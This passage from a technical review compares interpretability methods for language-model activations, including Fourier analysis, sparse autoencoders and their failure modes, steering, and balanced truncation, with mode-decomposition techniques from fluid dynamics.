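Tamkin and colleagues also trained BERT with filters on its last layer, assigning a different band to each fifth of the neurons. Accuracy rose from 32.2% to 51.0% on topics and from 47.1% to 54.0% on utterances, and fell from 95.9% to 94.4% on parts of speech. The same approach is harder to use in a model that generates text one word at a time, because reconstructing positions from a filtered Fourier transform mixes later tokens into earlier ones (*FourierQK*, 2026). This is not a problem when analysing a finished recording, but putting the filtered activations back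 into the model would leak the words it is supposed to predict.

These filters also don't single out any directions. Applying the same filter to all 768 neurons is equivalent to applying it to every direction in the space, so the results in the table would be identical in any basis. SPOD would also find the directions that vary together within each band.

### Sentences with a fixed rhythm

An, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Frequency Tagging Probe (HFTP)*, look for specific frequencies using a technique from neuroscience. They build texts entirely from four-word English sentences or four-syllable Chinese sentences, each made of two phrases of equal length. If we assign the words or syllables a rate of four per second, phrases arrive at 2 Hz and sentences at 1 Hz, so a neuron that tracks sentences should have a peak at 1 Hz.

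One study takes the Fourier transform of each feed-forward neuron's activations in six models. It looks for neurons that meet two criteria: the peak in the spectrum must be stronger than chance, judged against 1,000 random reorderings of the neuron's activations, and it must stand out from a control text with scrambled word order. In the layer with the largest share of such neurons, 27% meet both criteria in Gemma, 22% in Gemma 2, 11% in Llama 2 and 4.5% in Llama 3.1.

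Layers with many sentence neurons also have many phrase neurons, with correlations between 0.75 and 0.99. An and colleagues infer that the models process sentences and phrases by similar mechanisms, but part of the correlation could have a simpler explanation. A neuron that responds only to the first word of each sentence produces the pattern 1, 0, 0, 0, whose Fourier transform has equal peaks at 1 Hz and 2 Hz, so it would look sensitive to phrases without responding to them. The scrambled control doesn't rule this out. Scrambling also removes regularities such as a verb always coming third, so some "sentence neurons" may just respond to verbs.

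Sentences in ordinary text vary in length, so their energy would spread over many frequencies. An and colleagues also test their probe on natural text, but their main results depend on a regular rhythm that most writing lacks.

### Slow variation in deeper layers

Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026), in *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, avoid choosing a frequency in advance. They centre and rescale the activations at a layer, then compute the average dot product between activations τ tokens apart:

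c(τ) = average of φ_(T−τ) · φ_T

For a stationary signal, this autocorrelation contains the same information as a power spectrum summed over all directions, because each is the Fourier transform of the other. If the autocorrelation falls slowly, much of the energy is at low frequencies.

The first test uses artificial 32-token texts with a known structure. A hidden variable at the top of a tree determines two others, each of which determines two more, and so on down to the tokens. Variables higher in the tree therefore affect longer stretches of text. In the fourth layer of a small transformer trained on these texts, the autocorrelation drops in steps at lags of 2, 4 and 8 tokens, exactly where the governing variable changes. The model's codes for these variables account for 55% to 95% of the measured values. This is unusually good evidence that a timescale in the activations corresponds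 to something specific, though the codes change abruptly at block boundaries and so resemble Haar wavelets more than sine waves.

For real text, Cagnetta and Acevedo use five models, from Pythia-160M to Gemma 2 9B. The total autocorrelation rises with depth in all of them, and so does the typical number of consecutive tokens for which an SAE feature stays active. Part of the rise in autocorrelation comes from each text having its own average activation, which is variation at zero frequency. With that average subtracted, the total roughly levels off in the second half of the network.

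Removing one long-lasting SAE feature from the recorded activations lowers the autocorrelation by 3% to 13%, compared with at most 0.7% for a short-lived feature. This confirms that long-lasting features contribute to the slow variation. The test provides little evidence about whether the model uses them, because it recalculates the dot products without running the rest of the network.

Attention may also produce some of the slowness. *Learning Advanced Self-Attention for Linear Transformers in the Singular Value Domain* (2025) proves that attention acts as a low-pass filter. Its weights are positive and sum to one, so its output is an average over tokens, and averaging suppresses rapid changes. In the artificial-text model, the autocorrelation before training is the same at every lag, which Cagnetta and Acevedo attribute to nearly uniform attention. Training replaces this flat curve with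 the steps, so averaging alone can't explain the steps.

### Does low frequency mean important?

Low frequencies often hold most of the energy. *FreqKV* (2025) relies on this to compress the keys and values, the vectors that attention stores for every earlier token. *FAEDKV* (2025) removes one frequency band at a time from the keys and values and measures the effect on performance. It finds that low bands often matter more, but many high bands matter too, so discarding all the high bands could hurt performance. *FAEDKV* also notes that the cosine transform favours low frequencies because it implicitly extends the signal with its mirror image. Ranking frequencies by energy thus has the same weakness as ranking directions by variance, since a low-ranked component can still matter to performance.

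High frequencies also seem to contain much of the specific content. *FourierSampler* (2026) sorts the tokens of a large text collection by whether low or high frequencies dominate, and finds that conjunctions and prepositions lean towards low frequencies and nouns towards high ones. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports the same split for features with learned timescales. A low-pass filter might therefore keep a passage's structure but lose what it is about at each point.

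### What SPOD would need from text

None of these studies computes SPOD modes of activations. SPOD could reveal patterns that PCA can't, such as one direction that regularly becomes active a few tokens after another. The delay would have to be fairly consistent, since otherwise the phases would cancel.

SPOD also assumes stationarity, which means that the average activation and its variance are the same at every token position, and the correlation between two activations depends only on how far apart they are. Starting each excerpt at a random place in a long document makes the words roughly stationary, but not the activations, because the model computes the first activation with no context and the 500th with 499 earlier tokens. This is consistent with the non-stationarity that Lubana and colleagues measured. Researchers could drop the early positions and subtract each remaining position's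 average, but the correlations might still change along the text.

Context length limits the frequency resolution. GPT-2 reads at most 1,024 tokens, so the longest cycles that a Fourier transform can separate are 1,024, 512 and 341 tokens. Cutting each text into blocks of 256 tokens would make the resolution worse. Treating each text as one block is better, because texts are easy to collect and 10,000 of them would provide far more averaging than the jet's 78 blocks. Longer contexts would give finer resolution, but a longer text is more likely to change subject or style.

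Position may not be the best measure of distance, since attention can link words hundreds of tokens apart. *A Graph Signal Processing Perspective on Numerical Sequence Representations* (2026) therefore measures variation in two ways, between adjacent positions and between tokens that attention connects. An activation pattern could change rapidly by the first measure and slowly by the second.

Depth is much less suited to frequency analysis. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, so a text provides 13 states across depth, including the initial embedding. That is enough for only seven distinct frequencies, including zero, and a 36-layer model allows only 19. More texts improve the averages but can't add frequencies. There is also little reason to expect stationarity across depth, because the layers have different weights.

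Lumley's original space-time POD doesn't require stationarity and may suit depth better. Fluid dynamicists analyze each frequency separately partly because a stationary flow lasts indefinitely and so has infinite total energy. That reason doesn't apply to a network with 12 layers. We could stack a token's 13 states into one vector of 9,984 numbers and run PCA over many texts. Each mode would describe a pattern across all the layers, including any growth, without assuming that the pattern oscillates. The later layers would still dominate the modes unless we rescaled them.

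## What does sparsity find that orthogonal modes cannot, and what does it break up?

If a network uses superposition, a sparse dictionary can give every feature its own direction, but methods such as POD and DMD can't, because they return at most one mode per dimension.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, write an activation under superposition as

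x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + a_m f_m

This looks like an expansion in modes, but m is much larger than the number of dimensions, and most coefficients are zero for any snapshot.

Superposition is possible because a high-dimensional space contains many directions that are nearly at right angles to each other. Two random unit vectors in GPT-2's 768 dimensions typically have an inner product of about 0.036, or 1/√768. Suppose a later layer measures a feature by taking the inner product of the state with the feature's direction. If 20 other features are active with a strength of 1, they disturb the measurement by about 0.16, which is tolerable. If 700 are active, the disturbance is about 0.95, nearly as large as the feature itself, so superposition works only if few features are active at once.

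### Three directions in a plane

A small example shows what sparsity adds. Take three unit vectors u₁, u₂ and u₃ in a plane, 120 degrees apart, and suppose that each snapshot is one of them, chosen with equal probability. The average is zero and the covariance matrix is

R = (u₁u₁ᵀ + u₂u₂ᵀ + u₃u₃ᵀ) / 3 = I / 2

The variance is one half in every direction, so PCA has no preferred answer, and more data would not help.

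When sparse coding uses only one atom (a member of the dictionary) per snapshot, three atoms along the three vectors reproduce every snapshot exactly, while a single principal component misses half the variance. Penalising the sum of the coefficients' absolute values also favours the correct dictionary. This sum is 1 for every snapshot with the three atoms, but averages between 1.24 and 1.29 with two perpendicular axes, depending on their rotation.

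An SAE's encoder can compute this code in one step by taking the inner product of the snapshot with each atom and replacing negative values with zero. For u₁ the inner products are 1, −½ and −½, so the code is (1, 0, 0).

This encoder is less accurate when two features are active together. For u₁ + u₂ the inner products are ½, ½ and −1, so the encoder finds the right features but halves their strengths. Full sparse coding, which searches for the best code for each snapshot, can recover the correct strengths.

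### How the main SAE designs differ

An SAE computes a code z from the activation x and then a reconstruction x̂ from the code:

z = g(Wx + b)

x̂ = Dz + c

Training uses the sparse coding objective introduced earlier, in which λ weights the penalty R. The designs differ mainly in the function g and in R.

The original design uses ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, and penalises the sum of the coefficients. The penalty makes the coefficients too small. If an atom has true strength a and is at right angles to the others, training chooses its coefficient z to minimise (a − z)² + λz, which gives z = a − λ/2. Later designs limit the number of active features more directly.

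Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, show that the choice of g also determines which concepts an SAE can isolate:

| Design | Which features are active | What it assumes about concepts |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Those with a positive value | A flat boundary separates each concept from the rest |
| JumpReLU | Those above a learned threshold | The same |
| TopK | The k with the largest values | Concepts differ in angle, and all need the same number of dimensions |

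A TopK design with k = 1 suits the three vectors in the plane, but a concept that occupies a two-dimensional plane needs k = 2. No fixed k suits a model that contains both kinds of concept. Hindupur and colleagues designed an alternative, SpaDE, which allows for curved boundaries and concepts of different dimensions, and they report that it finds concepts the other designs miss.

Recent tests include two further variants. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch of tokens, so one token can use more features than another. Matryoshka SAEs train nested dictionaries, in which the first features must give a usable reconstruction without the later ones.

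### A travelling wave

Sparsity makes the description of the travelling sine wave worse. The wave's two POD modes have coefficients (cos θ, sin θ), where θ is the phase, so the snapshots lie on a circle and the two modes reproduce them exactly.

Now suppose a dictionary may use only one atom at a time, with a positive coefficient. The best arrangement spaces N atoms evenly around the circle. A snapshot at an angle δ from the nearest atom leaves an error with energy sin²δ, and δ is at most π/N. The worst-case error is therefore

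sin²(π/N)

| Atoms | Worst-case error | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 15% | 5% |
| 32 | 1% | 0.3% |

Reducing the worst-case error to 0.1% takes about 100 atoms. Each atom is a still picture of the wave at one phase. With eight atoms, a different one is active in each eighth of the cycle. Standard SAE training doesn't use the order of the snapshots, so nothing in it links one atom to the next, though some newer designs add a term that does.

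Two active atoms are enough to remove the error, even with a dictionary as small as the three vectors at 120 degrees, but a larger dictionary can still reduce a penalty on the sum of the coefficients. For a snapshot halfway between two neighbouring atoms, the coefficients sum to 2 with three atoms, 1.08 with eight and 1.005 with 32.

Feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary replaces one feature with several narrower ones, can arise this way. Splitting may reveal real distinctions within a concept, but here it only divides a continuous variable into more pieces.

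### Curved features in a language model

Language models also represent some concepts along curves. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) studies layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B using sentences that differ mainly in one concept. The activations for days of the week form a loop, while those for colours form a bowl-shaped surface. These shapes seem to affect the model's output, since moving an activation gradually from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday changes the output probabilities smoothly.

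They distinguish three ways in which an SAE can represent a curve:

- In compact capture, the same few atoms are active all along the curve and work as coordinates, like the two POD modes of the wave.
- In shattering, each atom covers its own stretch, as with one atom at a time.
- In dilution, many atoms cover overlapping stretches.

Bhalla and colleagues prove that an ideal encoder compactly captures a shape spanning k dimensions if k atoms span the same space, the reconstruction is accurate, and no two atoms in the dictionary have an inner product above about 1/(2k − 1). A flat circle spans two dimensions, so its limit is one third. Eight atoms spaced evenly around the circle exceed this limit, because neighbours have an inner product of 0.71.

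In tests on artificial data with 48 known shapes, the SAE captured the shapes best when it could use about four atoms per snapshot. On Llama, the researchers trained SAEs of five designs and analysed only those that explained over 85% of the variance. These SAEs showed dilution, meaning that they used many more atoms to reconstruct a curve than the curve has dimensions.

Individual features can still be easy to interpret. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a less technical account of the same work, describes one feature labelled as cold weather and another labelled as extreme heat, at opposite ends of a temperature curve. Among the features for calendar years, some respond to the last digit, so they are active every ten years, while others indicate the decade. A reader who examines these features one at a time may not notice that each set represents a single variable.

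Bhalla and colleagues find such groups by looking at which features are active together and which exclude each other. They fit an Ising model, borrowed from the physics of magnets, to separate direct links between features from indirect ones. Comparing the features' directions works less well, because features on opposite sides of a loop point in very different directions. The Ising method recovers the known temperature and colour curves and also finds an unexpected one, for the degree of measurement uncertainty in scientific text. However, the comparison of grouping methods covers only three concepts with three features each, and the researchers call their approach a workaround.

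### Sparse dictionaries for flows

Fluid dynamicists have tried sparse coding for a different reason. They wanted to keep the small eddies that a truncated POD tends to lose. In *Model order reduction using sparse coding exemplified for the lid-driven cavity*, Deshmukh, McNamara and colleagues (2016) looked for a compact set of modes that spans all the scales in the data. They tested the method on a closed box of fluid with one sliding wall. Galerkin models built from the sparse modes predicted the flow significantly better than those built from POD modes.

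The result shows that sparsity can be useful even when nobody needs to interpret the modes. The test is also better than reconstruction, because the modes have to support a model that predicts how the flow evolves. Researchers rarely test SAE features this way.

*Interpreting CFD Surrogates through Sparse Autoencoders* (Hu and Liu, 2025) applies an SAE to a neural network that simulates flow past cylinders of different sizes and positions. The network represents each point of the simulation grid with 128 numbers, and the SAE rewrites these using a dictionary of 1,024 features. Different features are most active at different points in the vortex-shedding cycle.

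To test whether the features match the physics, Hu and Liu add up the activations of the leading features at each grid point. They then check whether the points with the highest totals are among the 10% with the most vorticity. The F1 score combines the share of selected points that are correct with the share of correct points that the method finds:

| Method | F1 score |
|---|---|
| SAE, features chosen by variance or average size | 0.60 |
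| SAE, features chosen by entropy | 0.55 |
| Length of the network's vector | 0.55 |
| PCA | 0.49 |
| Random points | 0.09 |

The SAE's advantage over PCA is less convincing than it looks, because PCA used only an eighth as many directions and the length of the vector alone gave better results than PCA did. The score also depends on the features' combined activity, so it can't show that any single feature corresponds to a vortex. Hu and Liu show three features that are active in separate parts of the flow, which is better evidence for individual features, but they chose these as representative examples.

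### What SAEs leave out or merge

An SAE's reconstruction always leaves some error. Engels, Riggs and Tegmark found in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* that a linear function of the activation predicts about half of the error vector and more than 90% of its length. Larger SAEs mostly had high error on the same texts as smaller ones.

The linear and nonlinear parts of an SAE's error may have different causes. If an SAE returned every activation x at 90% of its true size, the error would be 0.1x, which is linear in x. When eight atoms are used one at a time to reconstruct the travelling wave, a linear function of the snapshot predicts only 5% of the error's energy. Curved features could therefore account for some of the nonlinear part. Engels and colleagues found that the nonlinear part contains fewer features that an SAE has yet to learn than the linear part does. Searching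 harder for the best code at each token reduced the nonlinear part only slightly, while using SAE outputs from earlier layers reduced it more.

Sparsity can also merge features that should be separate. Suppose a model represents "animal" and "elephant" by unit vectors at right angles, and both are active whenever a text mentions an elephant. Representing them with two separate atoms requires coefficients that sum to 2, while a single atom pointing halfway between the vectors requires a coefficient of only √2, or about 1.41. Training may therefore produce an "animal" feature that is active for dogs and horses but not for elephants, because the elephant atom already includes the animal direction.

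David Chanin and co-authors call this feature absorption. It is a serious problem for monitoring because a feature that looks like a reliable detector may have exceptions that its most active examples don't reveal. Chanin and co-authors also describe feature hedging, in which a dictionary that is too small mixes correlated features, so changing the dictionary's size can replace one problem with another.

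### Do SAEs recover the right features?

Researchers can't check this directly in a language model because they don't know the true features. Korznikov and colleagues therefore built artificial activations from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. They gave each SAE the correct dictionary size and number of active features.

When all the features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost none, even though they explained about 67% of the variance. For BatchTopK, only three of the 3,200 features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any learned atom.

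In a more realistic test, the most common features were up to 20,000 times as frequent as the rarest. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered only 7–9%. Nearly all the recovered features were common.

An SAE can score so well with so few correct features because, under these settings, the most common 8% of features produce about 55% of the total energy. The reconstruction loss therefore gives rare features very little weight, so sparse dictionaries share PCA's bias towards whatever contributes most to the squared error.

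Korznikov and colleagues then used Gemma-2-2B to compare ordinary SAEs with SAEs whose atoms or encoder weights stayed at their random starting values. In a "soft-frozen" version, the atoms could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting directions.

The soft-frozen version nearly matched the ordinary SAEs:

| Test | Ordinary SAE | Soft-frozen SAE |
|---|---|---|
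| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of written feature descriptions | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Identifying a concept from one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These results are weaker evidence against SAEs than they first appear, because an atom can turn by 37 degrees and still have a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting direction. An atom that starts at right angles to a real feature can therefore reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with it. Two random directions in this model typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so a soft-frozen dictionary can learn a lot.

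The fully frozen versions are a stricter comparison, and most of their scores are clearly worse. They explain about 60% of the variance and score roughly 0.6 on changing facts. But when the codes are slightly less sparse, an SAE with completely random atoms identifies concepts as accurately as an ordinary one, with both scoring 0.70. With more than 70,000 features to choose from, one is likely to match a concept by chance. Korznikov and colleagues regard their work as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict against SAEs.

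In 2025, Heap and co-authors trained SAEs on transformers with random weights and found the features about as interpretable as those from trained transformers. This may be partly because each word has its own starting vector even in an untrained network, so an SAE can find a direction that is active for that word. A feature that is easy to describe may therefore reflect the structure of the text and reveal little about what the network has learned.

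### Probing and steering

A practical test of SAE features is whether they make another task easier, such as probing, where a simple classifier is trained to detect a concept in a model's activations. SAEs might help when there are few labelled examples, because the classifier could rely on a handful of relevant features. Kantamneni and co-authors tested this in 2025 with scarce, unbalanced and mislabelled data. SAE features sometimes helped on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods brought no consistent improvement.

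Steering means changing a model's activations to make it write about a chosen concept. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs with simpler methods and found that the SAEs performed poorly. Prompting was much more effective than the other methods, including LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer rated 0 on any of them scores 0.

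Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, reply that the problem lay largely in how researchers chose and labelled the features. They take posts that users of 11 Stack Exchange forums had already tagged by topic, and look for features in Gemma 2 9B that are active on posts with a particular tag. They also test 20 steering strengths and choose the best one for each feature, whereas *AxBench* uses one strength for all features. On several forums, their scores come close to the LoRA score from *AxBench*, though prompting remains better.

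The improvement is real but hard to compare with the original result. The LoRA score comes from the concepts in *AxBench*, and the new topics may be easier, since prompting also scored higher on them. Jørgensen and Hansen test only the 50 best matches that pass their filters, so the result shows that an SAE contains some good steering directions, but not that it has one for every concept a user might want.

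Jørgensen and Hansen's results do support the claim that labels help find these directions. Features selected by their method steered better than random ones, even when both sets kept their original labels. High sparsity made little difference. They nevertheless describe steering as a form of controlled damage to the model and see SAEs as more useful for research than for products.

Bhalla and colleagues offer another explanation for weak steering results, which is also relevant to why SAEs trained from different random starts disagree. Changing a feature's coefficient from z to α, while keeping the SAE's reconstruction error, adds (α − z) times the feature's direction to the activation. This moves the activation in a straight line, so if activations lie along a curve, the change can move it off that curve.

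For example, suppose the travelling wave has a phase of 90 degrees, so its coefficients are (0, 1), and we want to move it to a phase of zero, at (1, 0). If we set the coefficient of the zero-phase atom to 1, we get (1, 1). The phase is now 45 degrees and the amplitude is 41% too large. A larger coefficient brings the phase closer to zero but increases the amplitude further.

Moving between the averages for Wednesday and Thursday avoids much of this problem, but it requires labelled examples of both days, and Jørgensen and Hansen's method needs labels too. SAEs originally appealed to researchers partly because they find features without labels. Neither reply shows that those features are good for steering unless someone first uses labels to select or combine them.

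## Should directions be ranked by their effect on the output?

PCA and ordinary SAEs optimize directions for reconstructing activations. Their objectives penalize an error that makes no difference to later layers as much as an error of the same size that changes the model's answer. Control engineers have long accounted for this difference with balanced truncation, which keeps the directions that inputs excite strongly and that also strongly affect the output.

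*Nonlinear Balanced Truncation Model Reduction Through Scalable Taylor Series* (Corbin and Kramer, 2026) traces balanced truncation to Kalman's work in the 1960s, which identified the parts of a system that play no role in how outputs respond to inputs. In 1981 Moore pointed out that a model can also leave out parts that play almost no role, and showed how to measure how large a part's role is.

### Two matrices and a change of coordinates

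The method applies to a stable linear system with inputs e and an output y:

x′ = Ax + e

y = Cx

It uses two matrices. One is the controllability Gramian P, which measures how strongly the inputs excite each direction. For white-noise inputs, P is the steady-state covariance matrix Σ, so ranking directions by P alone is the same as POD.

The observability Gramian Q measures how strongly each direction affects the output. If the system starts at x and receives no further input, the squares of its outputs from then on add up to xᵀQx. Q satisfies

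Q = AᵀQA + CᵀC

If we observe only x₁ in the earlier two-variable system, where A has rows (0.9, 5) and (0, 0.5), then C = (1, 0). A unit kick to x₁ gives the outputs 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on, whose squares add up to 5.3. A unit kick to x₂ gives 0, 5, 7, 7.55 and so on, whose squares add up to 463.

| | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Excitation by the inputs (diagonal of P) | 468 | 1.33 |
| Effect on the output (diagonal of Q) | 5.3 | 463 |

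Ranking by P puts x₁ far ahead of x₂, but ranking by Q puts it far behind. Balanced truncation combines the two rankings by changing coordinates to x = Tz, which changes P to T⁻¹P(T⁻¹)ᵀ and Q to TᵀQT. It chooses T so that both become the same diagonal matrix. The diagonal entries, about 59 and 10 here, are the Hankel singular values, which are the square roots of the eigenvalues of PQ.

This ratio of 6 to 1 is much smaller than the ratio of about 370 to 1 between the variances of the two principal directions. Hankel singular values measure amplitudes and variances are squares, so it is fairer to square the Hankel singular values before comparing them. The squared values have a ratio of about 36 to 1, which is still only about a tenth of the ratio between the variances.

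Balancing also removes the dependence on units that affects PCA. Recording x₂ in units 100 times smaller multiplies its entry in P by 10,000 and divides its entry in Q by 10,000, so the Hankel singular values stay the same. *Modeling of Transitional Channel Flow Using Balanced Proper Orthogonal Decomposition* (Ilak and Rowley, 2007) proves that the method doesn't depend on the inner product for the state, although it does depend on those for the inputs and outputs. This is attractive for activations, which have no agreed measure of length. An analyst still has to decide how to measure a change in the output, but there are standard statistical ways to compare the probabilities that a language model outputs.

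### Different ways to write and read a mode

Balanced truncation returns two vectors for each mode. The balancing mode is the pattern that the model adds to the state. The adjoint mode determines the coefficient, which is how much of that pattern a given state contains. POD uses the same vector for both purposes.

For the two-variable system, the first balancing mode is proportional to (1, 0.034), within two degrees of the x₁ axis. The leading POD mode is within one degree of the same axis, so the two are almost identical. The adjoint mode is very different. It is proportional to (1, 8.74), which gives the coefficient

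z = (x₁ + 8.74x₂) / 1.30

If we keep only this mode, the system becomes

z′ = 0.94z + 0.77e₁ + 6.7e₂

and z is the estimate of x₁. The variance of z settles at about 390. The true variance of x₁ is 468, while the one-variable POD model gives only 14.5. After a unit kick to x₂, the balanced model's output jumps to 6.7 and then decays. The true output takes three steps to reach its peak of 7.55, so the model gets the size of the response roughly right but loses the delay.

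At any input frequency, the error in the balanced model's gain is also guaranteed to be at most twice the sum of the discarded Hankel singular values, or about 20 here. For comparison, the full system's largest gain is about 100. No other linear model with one variable can have a worst-case error below 9.9.

An SAE also has separate vectors for these two jobs, one in its encoder and one in its decoder, but standard training adjusts both for reconstruction. The adjoint mode instead gives x₂ a large weight because of its later effect on x₁.

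### Balanced POD and the channel-flow test

For a flow with 100,000 measurements, each Gramian would have ten billion entries. Clarence Rowley's balanced POD (2005) avoids computing the Gramians, much as Sirovich's method of snapshots avoids computing the covariance matrix.

1. Simulate the linearised flow's response to an impulse at each input, and store the snapshots in X.
2. Simulate the adjoint equations once for each output, and store those snapshots in Y.
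3. Compute the singular value decomposition YᵀX = UΣVᵀ.
4. Form the balancing modes XVΣ^(−1/2) and the adjoint modes YUΣ^(−1/2).

If the output is the entire velocity field, step 2 would need one simulation for every number in the field. Rowley avoids this by first projecting the output onto a few POD modes, so that five or ten adjoint simulations are enough.

Ilak and Rowley tested the method on flow between two walls at a Reynolds number of 2,000. They applied a localised force in the centre of the channel, which created a disturbance that grew greatly before it decayed. The state consisted of 133,120 numbers. The first five POD modes captured 99.72% of the disturbance's energy, but the low-order POD models failed to reproduce its growth.

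A model with the nine highest-energy modes behaved almost exactly like one with the top three. Adding the tenth mode, which had 0.025% of the energy, improved the model significantly, and adding the seventeenth, with 0.0074%, improved it further. A model with only modes 1, 2, 3 and 10 did as well as one with the first ten. The researchers found modes 10 and 17 only by examining the set closely, because the two didn't stand out in the energy ranking.

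Three balanced modes reproduced the growth very well, except during an initial period. The three-mode model also stayed close to the full simulation when Ilak and Rowley raised the Reynolds number to 3,000 without recomputing the modes, while a POD model with 17 modes became unstable.

The first three POD modes and the first three balancing modes span almost the same subspace, so the improvement comes mainly from the adjoint modes, as in the two-variable system. Someone who looked only at pictures of the modes could conclude that the two methods agreed. The result covers only the linearised flow, though, and Ilak and Rowley left the comparison with a full nonlinear simulation for later work.

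Taira and colleagues describe a similar pattern in the wake of a flat-plate wing, where the balancing modes resemble POD modes but the adjoint modes show where a small disturbance can trigger a large one downstream. They also mention that the eigensystem realization algorithm avoids adjoint simulations by building an equivalent model from experimental responses alone. It doesn't provide the modes, though, so it would be less useful for interpretability.

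### Replacing the Gramians with covariances

Balanced POD assumes linear dynamics. Otto, Padovan and Rowley (2022), in *Model Reduction for Nonlinear Systems by Balanced Truncation of State and Gradient*, replace the two Gramians with quantities that an analyst can sample from a nonlinear system. Their method, CoBRAS, uses the state covariance W_x, which is the average of xxᵀ, and the gradient covariance

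W_g = average of ∇F(x)∇F(x)ᵀ

Here F is the function from the present state to a sequence of future outputs. CoBRAS looks for a projection Π onto r dimensions that minimises the average of

(x − Πx)ᵀ W_g (x − Πx)

PCA minimises the same expression without W_g, which gives more weight to errors that the outputs are more sensitive to. The calculation follows the balanced POD steps, with sampled states in X and sampled gradients in Y. The minimum equals the sum of the squared discarded singular values. If the states and inputs are jointly Gaussian, this sum is also an upper bound on the mean squared error of the best prediction of F from the kept coordinates.

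Otto and colleagues test CoBRAS on a simulated jet with 100,000 state variables. They fit 40-dimensional models to 12 disturbances of different sizes and test them on 25 others.

| Method | Reconstructing the flow | Forecasting the flow |
|---|---|---|
| POD | Best at nearly all times | Misses the growth |
| Balanced POD | Poor for large disturbances | Follows the early growth, then blows up |
| CoBRAS | Better than POD only early on | Follows the early growth, then plausible but inaccurate |

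POD, the best method for reconstruction, thus failed to forecast the most important event in the flow. Its leading modes lie mostly downstream, where the disturbance is large, but the growth starts upstream. But CoBRAS forecasts accurately for only a short time, and some choices of dimension give models that blow up on the larger disturbances.

CoBRAS projections are also a good starting point for an optimiser that adjusts the projection to reduce forecast error directly. The optimiser got stuck at a higher error when it started from POD. A version of CoBRAS with nonlinear coordinates did better still. With only 15 coordinates, it predicted the flow well even at late times, while the equivalent version of PCA was no better than predicting zero.

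We could apply the linear version to a transformer by taking x as the activation at one layer and F as the scores the model gives to possible next tokens. Backpropagation supplies the gradients, and Otto and colleagues show that gradients can identify the important directions from far fewer samples than values of F can. For example, suppose F is linear and depends on only ten directions in GPT-2's 768-dimensional activation space. Ten gradients of random combinations of the outputs almost always reveal those directions, whereas evaluating F at fewer than 768 activations leaves infinitely many possibilities. Changing activations and observing the output is therefore a much slower way to find important directions, unless the analyst already has candidates.

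Averaging gradients over many states gives each direction a single importance, which may be too simple for a nonlinear system. In the nonlinear theory that Corbin and Kramer use, each singular value depends on how far the state has moved along its coordinate, so a direction that matters little near the resting state can become important farther from it. The theory's equations are very hard to solve, but Corbin and Kramer report solutions for polynomial approximations with up to 1,080 state variables, compared with six in the largest earlier example of this approach.

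### Which parts of a turbulent flow matter for a prediction?

Some recent fluid research ranks whole structures in a flow instead of directions. *Identifying regions of importance in wall-bounded turbulence through explainable deep learning* (2023) trains a neural network to predict the later velocity field of a turbulent channel flow from the current one. It then uses SHAP, a method based on Shapley values from game theory, to estimate how much each structure contributes to the prediction.

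A component's Shapley value is the average change in the output when we add that component, taken over every order in which we could add all the components. Suppose the output is 1 if at least one of two regions is present and 0 otherwise. Removing either region alone doesn't change the output, so removing them one at a time would give both an importance of zero. Their Shapley values are one half each, because each region is added first in half of the orders and changes the output from 0 to 1 only then. The number of combinations doubles with every extra component, so SHAP has to approximate the values for large sets.

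The most important structures did not always have the largest Reynolds shear stress, a standard criterion for identifying structures that measures how strongly velocity fluctuations carry momentum across the flow. *Classically studied coherent structures only paint a partial picture of wall-bounded turbulence* (2024) finds that the SHAP regions only partly agree with traditional categories. Close to the wall they match sweeps, in which fast fluid moves towards the wall, and further out they mainly match ejections, in which slow fluid moves away from it.

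The ranking in the same work depends on the network, the quantity it predicts and whatever replaces a structure when SHAP removes it, so the work goes too far in presenting the ranking as objective and free of preconceived bias. A network could also predict the flow accurately by relying on a region that only accompanies the real cause.

*What explainable deep learning reveals about wall-bounded turbulence* (2026) cites a result by Encinar and Jiménez that helps explain why energy only sometimes seems to be a good guide. In turbulence without walls, kinetic energy predicts where disturbances grow most in absolute terms much better than where they grow most relative to their initial size. Rankings of activation directions can differ in the same way. A gradient gives the effect per unit of change, while removing a direction gives the effect of all the activation along it. Balancing uses both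 the typical size of the change, through W_x, and its effect per unit, through W_g.

### The Local Interaction Basis

Interpretability researchers have tried something very close to balancing. Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), in *The Local Interaction Basis*, wanted a basis that leaves out directions with no effect on later layers and in which each feature affects only a few features of the next layer. They start at the final layer and work backwards, with two steps at each layer:

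1. Run PCA, drop directions with almost no variance and whiten the rest.
2. Compute the gradients of the next layer's features with respect to these whitened activations, then rotate to the singular vectors of all the gradients stacked together. Drop directions with almost no effect, and scale the others by their singular values.

After whitening, the covariance is the identity matrix, so the rotation in step 2 makes both the covariance and the gradient covariance diagonal. Apart from scaling and centring, the resulting directions are the ones CoBRAS would find with the next layer's features as the output.

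The Local Interaction Basis helped in small networks. One test used transformers trained to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. In the middle layer, across five such models, PCA included about 14 directions that seemed irrelevant to the answer, compared with three for the Local Interaction Basis. But the Local Interaction Basis directions were not consistently easier to interpret.

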